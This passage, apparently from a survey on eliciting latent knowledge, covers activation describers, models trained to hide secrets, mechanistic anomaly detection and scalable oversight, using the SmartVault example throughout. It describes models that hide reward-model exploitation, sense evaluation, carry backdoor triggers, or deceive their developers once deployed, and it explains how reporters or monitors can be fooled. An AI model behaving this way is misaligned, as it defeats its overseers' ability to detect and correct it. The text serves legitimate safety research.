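The earlier two-feature example shows how this differs from training on answers. Let the activations be t for the truth and 2b for a person's belief, and suppose they agree in 99% of cases, with +1 and −1 equally common. A description that gives only the belief achieves an FVE of 0.992, because the reconstructor can nearly always infer t from b. Adding the truth raises the overall FVE by less than one percentage point. But in the rare cases where tampering succeeds, it removes a squared error of about 3.9 from a vector whose squared length is 5. Reconstruction therefore rewards the describer for conveying the tampering even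 if no person has ever detected it, which labels from a deceived person can't do.

A description has limited space, so it may leave out a rare fact in favor of details that help more to rebuild the activation vector. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found signs of this. All their measures of usefulness improved during the first 100 rounds of training. Over the next 400, descriptions became less informative about a text's historical period and about how the model had solved a math problem, even though reconstruction kept improving.

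The reward also doesn't depend on what the words mean. If the describer wrote "safe" whenever the diamond was gone, and the reconstructor learned to read "safe" that way, the reconstruction would be just as accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the objective makes descriptions readable or faithful. They rely on a warm start, in which both models first train on another model's guesses about what a language model would be thinking at a given point in a text. Some early runs without this step produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. When the models had a warm start, paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French did little damage to reconstruction, so the two models probably weren't using a private code. But the guesses came from a model that saw only the text, so they can't teach the describer the right words for something the text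 doesn't reveal.

### Models trained to keep a secret

Researchers can test a describer by giving the subject model a secret that they already know. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model for this purpose:

- Taboo models hint at a secret word without saying it, like the model in the group's earlier study.
- User-gender models answer as if the user is a woman, or in other versions a man, and deny knowing the user's gender.
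- Side-constraint models follow an instruction written in Base64, a simple encoding, and never reveal what it was.

The training included attempts to extract the secret, so simple questions usually got a refusal or a denial. The researchers did much better by writing the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and letting the model finish it, or by having it write the user's next message. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time on gender and the encoded instruction, but they rarely revealed the Taboo word. Tools that read the activations directly helped less, though they usually improved on guessing from the conversation. The same tools were almost no help when the researchers applied them to the original model, before it had learned the secret.

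Karvonen and colleagues tried their describer, which had never trained on activations from a model with a secret, on the same models. It named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that used the model's internals, and identified the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. On two of the three secrets, it matched or beat the methods that needed no access to the internals. On the third, the encoded instruction, getting the model to finish a sentence worked better.

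Later results on Taboo models vary a lot. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), one describer was right 6% of the time with activations from halfway through the network and 41% with those from three quarters of the way through. Bauer and colleagues report 46.6% accuracy for a single answer. When they took ten answers and kept only cases where at least eight agreed, precision rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases remained.

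Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) can reveal a model's secret without being given a question. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions of 12 Taboo models contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions, even though the describers were trained only on the models as they were before the secret was added.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues set a harder task, in which an AI agent had to find out why a model was misbehaving. The model had learned from a made-up academic paper that the reward models used in training share certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. Agents with an NLA sometimes found this explanation without access to the training data. Noqta, a website that summarized the results, puts their success rate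 at 12% to 15%, compared with under 3% for agents without an NLA.

The describer in that test began as a copy of the misbehaving model, so its weights already held some memory of the made-up paper. It might have recalled the paper instead of reading about it in the activations. However, NLAs trained at a later layer of the same model mentioned individual biases but not reward models, which is some evidence against this because it shows that the activations affected the descriptions.

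Starting from a copy of the suspect model can also cause the opposite problem, where the describer receives information but fails to report it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) tested describers built on Taboo models. They often failed to name their own model's secret word, although a linear probe could read the word from their internal activations far more often than chance. An ELK reporter built on a predictor that withholds information might fail in the same way.

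### Reading the activations or guessing

A correct description doesn't show where the describer got the information. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information privileged if it is available from a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs. They repeated a common test that asks, for example, what currency a country uses. A describer trained on LatentQA averaged 64%, and so did the same base model given only the text. In another experiment, they reconstructed the text from the activations and answered from the reconstruction, which did about as well as the describer on most categories. So a describer could pass the usual tests just by recovering the input text from the activations.

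The researchers then taught the subject model facts about invented people, which the describer couldn't have known. The describer mostly guessed each person's country of origin from their name. It was right 72% of the time when the facts fitted the stereotype suggested by the name, but only 3% of the time when the facts were shuffled among the people, and never when the countries were made up.

The reverse experiment, in which Li and colleagues trained the describer but not the subject model on made-up facts, is more worrying. The subject's activations should not have contained these facts, yet the describer gave the answers from its own training 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Lucky guesses explain some of this, since each question had at most ten possible answers. Still, a vault owner could easily mistake such an answer for the predictor's latent knowledge.

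Karvonen and colleagues replied with a new version of the shuffled test. Their full training mixture raised accuracy from about 5% to about 14% on open models, and a describer for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Since shuffled facts can't be guessed from names, the describers must have read at least some of them from the activations. The 14% figure is hard to judge because the subject models may not have represented the facts clearly. They answered open questions about these people correctly more than 80% of the time but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

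The strongest evidence that descriptions do more than recover the text comes from Bazzani and Mossing. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book, and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried, the model did better with NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations than with the text itself. A describer that only recovered the text and reasoned like the original model shouldn't have this advantage. These facts are also closer than a planted secret to the knowledge ELK is meant to elicit, because the model presumably learned to infer them in ordinary training to help it predict text. However, the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 could judge them far better from the text alone, so it was still possible to check the facts that Qwen3-8B couldn't report.

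Results on practical safety tasks have been less encouraging. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports answers too vague to be wrong, details confidently made up when the researchers asked for specifics, and many apparent successes that text inversion could explain. Bauer and colleagues think part of this is a measurement problem. On a test for flattery, the original describer scored 50% because it tended to answer "No" to everything. But the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" ranked the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.83.

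*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) makes text inversion explicit by training one model to rebuild the source text from an activation and having a separate, unmodified model answer questions from the rebuilt text. People can see what each answer was based on, and the method recovered more of the text's content than earlier describers did. For ELK, though, it comes close to deliberately building a human simulator. If the rebuilt text says that the camera shows a diamond, a sensible reader will answer that the diamond is safe.

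### Descriptions that don't rule anything out

An NLA's description can be specific enough to identify an activation and still be wrong about an important detail. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this on one NLA, using its own reconstructor to compare descriptions. The reconstructor ranked the true description of an activation above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it ranked the true one higher only 60.2% of the time. That test had 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, so the reconstructor may have done no better than the 50% expected by chance.

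Denamganaï's explanation is that training never requires a description to exclude a similar but false one. A description of the vault might mention a diamond, a pedestal and a security camera, which would distinguish the vault from nearly everything else in the training data. Whether the diamond is real may change the activation so little that getting it wrong barely increases the reconstruction error.

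Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that NLAs often make false claims about the text, at a rate that stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several positions were more likely to be true. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the errors by adding a final stage of training in which another model rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. That model could check only claims that the text confirms or contradicts, so this stage has the same gap as training the original reporter on questions that people can answer. The training could make the describer more accurate about the text without making it more accurate about what the predictor knows.

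### From planted secrets to unknown ones

Planting a secret makes the test easier in ways that wouldn't carry over to the SmartVault. Because the researchers know the secret, they can tune the describer until it gives the right answer. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two prompts for each secret and used validation data to pick the better one. The increase from 6% to 41% came from choosing the right layer, which nobody could have identified without known secrets. The best settings for planted secrets may also suit unknown ones, but this has not yet been shown.

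People also choose secrets they can put into words, such as "moon", a single word that the describer has seen countless times. The hard cases of ELK, such as an attack that no person has a concept for, are different. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information in activations can't be verbalized, such as a hidden trigger that a model responds to but can't describe.

How a secret got into a model may also affect how easy it is to find. Cywiński and colleagues initially trained the Taboo and gender models only on data related to the secret, which left such obvious traces in the activations that internal tools looked unrealistically good. They fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation, but they still expect secrets that arise naturally over long training to be more spread out and harder to find. Similarly, *Would this change your answer?* (2026)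 found that tools that read activations, including NLAs, clearly helped investigate models with planted behaviors but didn't help predict how changes to a prompt would affect ordinary models.

The most important difference is that a person who reads a Taboo model's conversation may not know the secret word, but has no particular reason to believe a wrong one. In the vault example, the footage suggests a definite false answer, and the predictor may represent both that answer and the true one. Asking the describer ten times and keeping only unanimous answers wouldn't help, because a describer that reports what people would believe could answer "safe" every time.

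Researchers can test whether a description changes when it should, even if nobody can check the description itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for evaluation awareness, meaning a model's belief that it is being tested. They counted how often NLA descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned a test. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model itself never mentioned being tested. The rate was 4% on transcripts of real coding work. It tended to fall when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. It also rose when they pushed the model's activations toward the concept of a test and fell when they pushed them away from it.

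These results all fit an NLA that reports the model's suspicion, but some also fit other explanations. An outside reader would also find the realistic prompts less like a test, so a describer that only recovered the prompt's text from the activations could produce the same pattern. Changing the activations directly gives better evidence that the describer reads them, though the describer may only be detecting the concept that the researchers put in. A vault owner could run similar experiments by staging thefts and checking whether the descriptions change, but only with kinds of tampering the owner already understands.

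## Explaining why a model gives an output instead of translating its beliefs

Probes and activation describers are both ways to find what the predictor represents about the diamond and put it into human terms. Since 2022, ARC has mostly worked on a method that skips this translation. The method would explain why the predictor forecasts footage of a diamond, then check whether a new forecast has the same explanation.

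### Reasons for consistency

The method grew out of an idea near the end of the 2021 ELK report. People expect a diamond that is in the room at minute 10 to be there at minute 11, and a reporter's answers should usually fit that expectation. Christiano and colleagues point out that a direct translator and a human simulator can both give such consistent answers, but for different reasons. The predictor must have some internal structure that keeps diamonds in place, and the direct translator is consistent because it exposes that structure, while the human simulator is consistent largely because it searches for a story that fits the observations.

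A reason can be thought of as a way to verify that the reporter's answers are probably consistent. The crudest way is to run the whole computation on many inputs and check the answers. A much shorter verification might be possible if one neuron represents "diamond in the room at minute 10", another represents "diamond in the room at minute 11", and a large weight connects them. Training could then favor reporters whose consistency has a simple reason, or a reason that depends more on the predictor than on the reporter.

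Another option is to treat consistency as evidence that the reporter matches the predictor's concepts to the right human ones. Suppose the odds of a correct match start at one in a million, and a random reporter would pass each of 30 independent checks half the time. A correct reporter would pass every check, so passing all 30 multiplies the odds by about a billion, to roughly 1,000 to 1 in favor. But if the reporter searches for answers that pass such checks, it would pass whether or not the match is correct, so passing is almost no evidence.

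### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Christiano described a version that needs no reporter in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). In the SmartVault it would work as follows:

1. The owner collects cases in which the footage shows a diamond because the diamond really is there.
2. An algorithm finds an explanation, in terms of the predictor's weights and these inputs, for why the predictor so often forecasts such footage.
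3. When a new plan also leads to footage of a diamond, the algorithm measures how much of that forecast the explanation covers.
4. If the explanation doesn't cover it, the owner rejects the plan.

Steady footage of a diamond needs explaining because millions of pixels from several cameras have to agree on one object that barely changes. If the predictor works like a physics simulation, the usual explanation is that the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. This explanation fails if a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The arrangement of atoms was not stable, and the picture stays the same only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. The explanation also fails if the thief tampers with the camera so that it no longer records light from the diamond. The owner can reject both plans without knowing which part of the predictor represents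 the diamond.

Anomaly detection uses the trusted cases differently from reporter training. A reporter trained on them can learn to report what a person would believe instead of what is true, because the two always agree in those cases. In anomaly detection, nothing is fitted to a person's answers, and what a watcher would believe is not part of what causes the footage. However, the owner gets only an alarm, not answers to questions, which is less than ELK requires.

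Christiano hopes the same method would catch a model that behaves well in training and turns on its developers later. The model's answers would vary with its beliefs about the world during training but with its strategy later, so a different mechanism would produce the later answers.

A real predictor would probably have many mechanisms that lead to footage of a diamond. Some might involve tampering, and nobody would know which. Suppose there are four:

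| Mechanism (the owner can't see these names) | Share of diamond footage in the trusted cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal the diamond | 70% |
| The door keeps the thief out | 25% |
| A guard stops the thief | 4.9% |
| The camera shows a looped feed | 0.1% |

The owner picks an ε larger than the share of the footage they think could have a bad cause. Any set of mechanisms that covers at least 1 − ε of the footage might be the complete set of good ones, so a new plan passes only if every such set explains its footage. With ε = 1%, a set can leave out the looped feed but not the guard, so the method flags a plan that relies on the loop and passes one that relies on the guard. With ε = 5%, a set can leave out the guard too, so the method also flags the second plan, which is a false alarm. Christiano expects such false alarms to be manageable, for example by making the trusted data cleaner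 so that ε can be smaller.

### Harmless novelty

Christiano considers a different kind of false alarm much more serious. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases, the first time the AI stops a thief, the diamond is on camera for a new reason. The method might flag a clever defense just as it flags a hacked camera. Vaniver argued in a comment on the forum version of Christiano's post that wanting to do things for unusual reasons is the typical important case. This seems right, since much of the point of using a very capable AI is to find plans that people wouldn't think of.

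Christiano's proposed fix uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When a defense works, the diamond stays in place, which makes both the camera and the plate look normal. A thief who hides a theft has to fake the two readings separately. The algorithm would therefore look for an explanation of why the sensors agree. If a plan involves tampering, an explanation can account for each reading without explaining why they agree. But if a plan uses a new defense, explaining either reading requires explaining how the defense keeps the diamond safe, and the diamond's presence then accounts for the agreement as it usually does.

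ARC put this idea mostly on hold until it had a better account of explanations. It's unclear how the test would treat a thief who attacks the sensors. An AI that protects the camera and the plate in different ways affects them separately, so an honest defense might look like tampering. Christiano adds that even an AI restricted to familiar mechanisms could find plans no person would understand. When the worry is deception, developers could look more closely at whatever the method flags.

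Christiano thinks existing models are better for testing anomaly detection than for testing ELK, because they don't yet pose hard instances of ELK. He suggests, for example, training a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behavior, and seeing whether a method given only clean data can recognize inputs that contain the trigger. Mallen and colleagues' "quirky" models, which make mistakes when "Bob" is in the prompt, allow a similar test. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tried many kinds of detectors on such models, and some separated normal from abnormal cases very well on some tasks. These results are evidence that unusual processing can leave a trace, but they don't test the harder part of ARC's plan, because the detectors score internal features without explaining the model's behavior.

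### Heuristic arguments

ARC wants to explain a model's behavior with heuristic arguments, which are weaker than proofs. It doesn't expect anyone to prove from a complex predictor's weights that diamonds tend to stay where they are. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity from a model's structure by assuming that the model's parts are independent until someone points out a correlation. In an interview with Filan (2023), ARC's Mark Xu discussed the hope that formalizing this kind of reasoning would let researchers define a mechanistic anomaly mathematically.

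Suppose the vault has three motion sensors, each on half the time and independent of the others. One circuit fires when sensors 1 and 2 are both on, another fires when sensors 2 and 3 are both on, and the alarm rings when both circuits fire. Each circuit fires a quarter of the time, so if they were independent, the alarm would ring 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of the time. A better argument includes the correlation that comes from both circuits using sensor 2, which adds another 1/16 and brings the estimate to 1/8. This is exactly right because the alarm rings only when all three sensors are on. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) uses the same circuit, without the vault, to show how assuming independence can go wrong.

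*Competing with sampling* calls estimates of this kind mechanistic, and contrasts them with estimates from random samples. Suppose a function has 2ⁿ possible inputs and the best available argument suggests that its average output is 0, but it returns 1 on the first 100 inputs tried. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator should give 100/2ⁿ, because there is no known structural reason to expect similar outputs on the other inputs. ARC wants this behavior, even though it looks perverse. It means that passing every test doesn't raise the estimate of how a model will do on untested inputs until something in its weights explains why it passed.

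### A standard for explanations nobody reads

Most interpretability researchers want explanations that people can at least partly understand. ARC expects the structure of neural networks to be too complex for that. Its explanations would be written in a formal language and used as input to an algorithm. They might be as large as the network and just as hard to read. Since nobody could judge such an explanation by reading it, ARC needs a formal standard of quality.

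Since 2025 that standard has been random sampling. Running a network on N random inputs gives an estimate of its average output, with an expected squared error equal to the output's variance divided by N. ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, roughly the size of the network, that lets a mechanistic estimator be at least as accurate in about the same time. Because an explanation could just contain the answer, the estimator has to do well on average over randomly chosen questions about the network.

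An explanation is little use if nobody can find it, so a second version of the principle has another algorithm build the explanation while the network trains, in about the time that training takes. This would roughly double the cost of training, which ARC calls a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

An estimator that matches sampling in every case would be most useful on networks with a lot of structure, where ARC expects it to do far better than sampling. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find it. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each one separately, with about three million runs in total. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally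 until it detects that the year is 2032. Ordinary tests would probably never reveal the deception.

Estimating rare failures doesn't solve ELK by itself. If the program that recognizes catastrophes relies on the camera, even a perfect estimate of how often it flags one leaves out every theft that the footage hides. ARC still plans to use anomaly detection for these cases. Developers would train the model to avoid outputs that the program recognizes as catastrophic and outputs that seem safe for an unusual reason.

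### Results on random networks

In *Competing with sampling*, ARC reported mechanistic methods that could compete with sampling on several mathematical problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. Its most detailed result so far is on neural networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a network's average output over random inputs without running it on any of them. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which every neuron feeds into every neuron of the next layer.)

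Their method describes the activations at each layer by statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure how far the activations depart from a bell-shaped distribution. The method starts with the known cumulants of the inputs and uses the weights to work out those of each layer in turn, ignoring most cumulants above a chosen order. This applies the same presumption as in the alarm example, on a much larger scale.

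Wu and colleagues prove that, for a network of fixed depth with n neurons in each layer, their best algorithm reaches a given accuracy about n times faster than sampling, ignoring constant factors. The proof covers only certain activation functions and fairly strict accuracy targets. In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, the algorithm outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling.

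The results on rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues' algorithm estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. That many samples would almost always contain no such event, so sampling would give an estimate of zero.

Wu and colleagues measured compute by counting arithmetic operations. Their algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, which the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) attributes to a lack of serious optimization. They also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. In June 2026, the center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited others to improve on the algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes for later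 rounds.

A random network hasn't learned anything, so it has no latent knowledge to elicit. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update an explanation each time training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder. In a trained network, some high-order correlations can become important, and the algorithm would need advice about which ones to track. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress on networks with a single, very wide hidden layer in which only the last layer of weights is trained, but it hadn't fully solved even that case.

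### Whether explanations can be found at scale

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* calls finding the explanations the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk, because there is no simple intuitive story for why it should be feasible. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left very skeptical. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he reports that the team usually gave its ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success, much higher than he would give. ARC nevertheless recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections.

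Matolcsi worries most about facts that have no explanation inside the model. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and its weights contain no further explanation. But if we could also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, the explanation would be useless for detecting deception. Explaining too much is also a problem. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity causes both. An algorithm that looked for the deepest explanation could use up its compute rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the parts that matter for safety.

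Another of his objections applies directly to the vault. People often explain events by the goals of whoever brings them about. For example, they expect food on the shelves because the store's employees are competent. Similarly, the camera footage might be explained by saying that the vault's AI wants the cameras to show a diamond and is good at getting what it wants. This explanation is equally true whether the AI guards the diamond or hacks the cameras, so the anomaly detector would not flag the theft.

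In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi, an ARC researcher said the plan had changed. ARC now aims to explain everything a network computes, and to accept facts without explanation only when they are about outside data. For a network with a trillion parameters, it hopes to find a single explanation of about the same size that helps to answer typical questions about the network, so nobody has to decide in advance which behaviors to explain. ARC would also prefer the facts it accepts about the data to be simple, like "Obama" following "Barack", and not like "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself.

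This is a clearer answer than ARC had in 2025, but the researcher acknowledges that it also makes the plan more ambitious. They think it moves the difficulty to the earlier steps, so the plan would at least succeed or fail sooner. The answer helps less if the vault's AI builds another AI to guard the diamond. The researcher says the first AI, like people, would then be uncertain whether the second was aligned, and that ARC's agenda can't guarantee that it is.

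## Combining better supervision, generalization and internal checks

ARC can't yet explain trained networks, and none of the other programs guarantees a direct translator. Developers could still use several methods at once. Debate might give people better labels, a strong model might generalize from those labels to questions nobody can judge, and probes might check the result. How much this helps depends on how often the methods fail in the same cases.

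### Stronger supervisors and better students

In a forum post, Ansh Radhakrishnan describes scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization as two approaches to one problem. Ordinary machine learning relies on labelers who are more capable than the model. Scalable oversight tries to restore that condition by making the supervisor more capable. Weak-to-strong generalization leaves the supervisor weak and tries to get the model to learn the right thing from imperfect labels.

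Radhakrishnan thinks that researchers should freely mix better supervision with weak-to-strong generalization. In one example, a person splits a task into subtasks for a weak model, and a stronger model learns to imitate the pair. Developers add noise to the labels so that the stronger model might learn something more robust than a simulation of the pair. Burns and colleagues had found that added noise reduced copying but didn't improve final performance, so this mixture may not achieve much. In another example, a person compares two replies after the model has criticized both, and a reward model trains only on the comparisons where the person felt confident. That would remove many careless labels. In the SmartVault, though, it would keep the labels for footage from a hacked camera that shows nothing wrong, because people would feel confident about those.

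One objection is that the two definitions overlap. If scalable oversight means any way of getting good behavior from an AI whose work people can only partly grade, weak-to-strong generalization is one kind of scalable oversight. It may also not be a method. Burns and colleagues introduced it as an analogy in which a small model stands in for a human supervisor. On this view, debate and the confidence loss are methods, and a weak-to-strong experiment is a way to test them. A plan to "apply weak-to-strong generalization" to human labels might then amount to training on the labels and hoping the model generalizes well.

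This is a fair complaint about plans that don't say what would make the student generalize well. The distinction is still useful, because a developer can improve the labels and the way the model generalizes from them separately. Radhakrishnan also wants to test both approaches the same way, by hiding the true answers in some domain and seeing which combination of methods comes closest to them.

Such tests are hard to run in practice because a judge has to be capable enough to follow a debate, while generalization is most interesting to study when the supervisor is far weaker than the student. The smallest supervisors in the 2023 experiments were much too weak to judge a debate.

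### Generalizing from the questions people can judge

*Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (Jan Leike, 2023) lists several ways to combine the two. In the simplest, people supervise the tasks they can judge with AI help, and developers rely on generalization for the rest. A model would learn the concept "truth" from questions that people can answer, then apply it to questions they can't. In a second version, people judge a set of debates and the strongest available model learns to extend their verdicts to new debates. Developers could also use generalization only as a check, by training a model under scalable oversight and then scoring it with a reward model trained on ordinary human labels.

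The tie between reporters is also a problem for this division of labor. Better oversight reduces the number of plans that nobody can label, but the reporter's answers on the rest, such as the last 20 of the 1,000 plans in the earlier example, still depend on how it generalizes.

Leike, who co-wrote the 2023 weak-to-strong paper, calls this step a "leap of faith on generalization" and would rather avoid it. A superhuman model should be able to recognize the questions that nobody can check, so if it turned against its developers, it would probably do so on those questions.

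Leike proposes adding many consistency checks. Developers could compare a model's claims with its answers to parts of the question and to rewordings of it, its own critiques, the answers of copies trained in other ways, and what interpretability tools find. A model that passes every check is either truthful or lying very consistently. Each new check makes lying harder, so with enough checks, lying consistently might require more ability than the model has.

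Christiano and colleagues are less hopeful about this race. They suspect that a cheating strategy always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. Choosing between consistent stories seems to require something more, such as a preference for simple models that have worked before. They also think that cheating could take less work than honest translation if the predictor is large enough, as with the correlation check described earlier. But they call this argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might give honesty a large advantage.

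Leike also makes an educated guess at how much the methods could achieve together. The target is a model with up to about 10,000 times the effective pretraining compute of a human-level one, or four factors of ten. Simple weak-to-strong generalization might cover one factor of ten, and the fact that evaluating work is easier than producing it might cover one or two more. Scalable oversight and other techniques would have to cover the rest. Adding these numbers up assumes that each method keeps working where the others stop, which is doubtful for an attack on the camera that no person has a concept for.

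### Experiments with assisted supervisors

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (Sang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to combine the two approaches. A 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model (the supervisor) judged whether answers to science questions were correct, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model (the student) was trained on its judgments. When another copy of the larger model first wrote background information on each question, the supervisor's accuracy rose from 67.6% to 74.9% and the student's from 82.6% to 84.8%. Combining 11 runs of this procedure raised these accuracies to 76.8% and 85.1%.

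After three rounds of debate, the supervisor was right 66.7% of the time and its student 82.2%, both slightly worse than with no assistance. Sang and colleagues think the long arguments confused the small judge. In one case, the judge correctly rejected an answer when asked directly but accepted it after reading the debate.

A separate test with GPT-2 models compared two ways of combining several supervisors. One gave a supervisor accuracy of 71.9% and a student accuracy of 73.1%. The other gave a less accurate supervisor (71.4%) but a more accurate student (73.8%). The differences are small, but they fit the earlier evidence that the kind of label errors matters as well as the number.

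Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had more success with a 7-billion-parameter supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter student:

1. Two copies of the larger model argue for opposite answers to each question over three turns.
2. Four copies of the smaller model train on true labels, each reading its own transcript of a debate about the question.
3. These four models label new questions, and the larger model trains on the average of their labels.

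The table compares this with ordinary training on the labels of an unassisted supervisor.

| Dataset | Unassisted supervisor | Student, ordinary labels | Student, debate-assisted labels | Ceiling | PGR, ordinary | PGR, debate-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 44.1% | 76.5% |
| BoolQ (reading) | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% | 51.3% | 69.2% |
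| CosmosQA (everyday reasoning) | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% | 30.4% | 56.5% |
| AnthropicHH (preferred replies) | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 35.0% | 70.0% |

The improvements in performance gap recovered (PGR) look large because the gaps are only two to four points wide. In the last row, even the ceiling accuracy is close to chance, so a PGR of 70% means almost nothing. On the other datasets, debate-assisted labels raised the student's accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points.

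Much of that gain came from using several different debates. On SciQ, PGR was 50.0% with one debate-assisted supervisor, 52.9% with four that read the same transcript, and 76.5% with four that each read a different one. Lang and colleagues don't report how accurate the assisted supervisors were, so it's unclear whether the student generalized beyond its supervisors or just had more accurate ones.

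The supervisors also learned to read debates by training on thousands of examples with true labels. The vault's owner could practice on debates about ordinary thefts, but not on debates about attacks that nobody has recognized. In both sets of experiments, the helper was the same pretrained model as the student, and nobody had trained it to mislead the supervisor. The results support giving a supervisor relevant information, at least when the supervisor can use it, but they don't show what a student learns about questions where an assisted supervisor is confidently wrong.

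EleutherAI trained probes to predict the weak supervisor's labels from the strong model's activations. It then tried using the probes' answers directly, training the student on those answers, and discarding the 10% of weak labels that the probes disagreed with most. All three methods generally did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training, though they occasionally did better on individual datasets. This isn't very surprising, since the probes' only source of truth was the labels the student already had. EleutherAI adds that even when a model generalizes well, developers need a more reliable signal than naive human supervision to confirm it.

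### Asking for a better overseer than any in training

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* reports two small tests of its method. In this method, each training prompt describes the evaluator, and the final prompt describes a better evaluator than any the model has seen.

In the first, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on political answers with four slants, two progressive and two conservative, and named the slant in each prompt. They then asked for answers that would suit an unbiased evaluator. The model treated opposing political requests even-handedly in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% when trained on the same answers without labels and 49.4% with shuffled labels. The original model scored 82.0% before this training, although it refused more requests. The labels therefore prevented a little under half of the drop that the biased data would otherwise have caused.

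An unbiased evaluator lies between a progressive and a conservative one, so the model could find it by balancing their opposite errors. But people who watch footage from a hacked camera all make the same error, so no mixture of their judgments would give the right answer.

In the second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B checked a user's answers to sums such as 4 + 7. A label in the prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was, which ranged from 33% to 100% in training and was 0% in the final test. Averaged over nine runs, accuracy was 73.8% with correct labels and 51.5% without them. Six of the runs learned to use the label, and the other three kept agreeing with the user's mistakes.

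The reward rule helps explain the successful runs. Correctly rejecting a wrong sum earned 1 point, while wrongly accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on the evaluator's suggestibility. Rejecting it earned more when suggestibility was below about 67%. Half of the training examples fell in that range, so the model was often rewarded directly for contradicting the user, and a label indicated when this would happen. Without the label, accepting and rejecting a wrong sum earned the same on average.

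In the vault, every real evaluator would reward the answer "safe" on the 20 plans that nobody understands. The change from unaided people to people with assistants might still point the model toward the truth, but neither experiment tests that kind of extrapolation. The researchers also chose which saved version of each model to keep by testing the versions at a suggestibility of 17%, which is outside the training range. A vault owner couldn't use this method without true answers for the harder cases.

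The method could also fail if a model treats the description as a clue to which real evaluator is grading it, and discounts an ideal evaluator as implausible. The researchers expect models to take the description at least partly at face value, but are uncertain about this.

Radhakrishnan suggests training on difficult subjects where people can check answers well. Designing secure cryptography, for example, might be as hard as alignment research, but people have put far more work into cryptography. A model could learn from strong supervision there and transfer what it learned to a subject of similar difficulty. For the vault, this might mean training on other buildings that someone can inspect afterwards. Some of the inspector's labels would cover tampering that fooled everyone watching, so training on them would penalize a human simulator. But the reporter could learn to tell the truth only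 about buildings that someone will inspect. Radhakrishnan has a similar concern about models that deliberately behave well in the subjects people can check.

### Several reporters and one alarm

An appendix to the 2021 ELK report describes what Christiano and colleagues would do if they had to use a powerful AI with little time to prepare. They would train many different reporters and treat a plan as suspect if any one reporter reported tampering.

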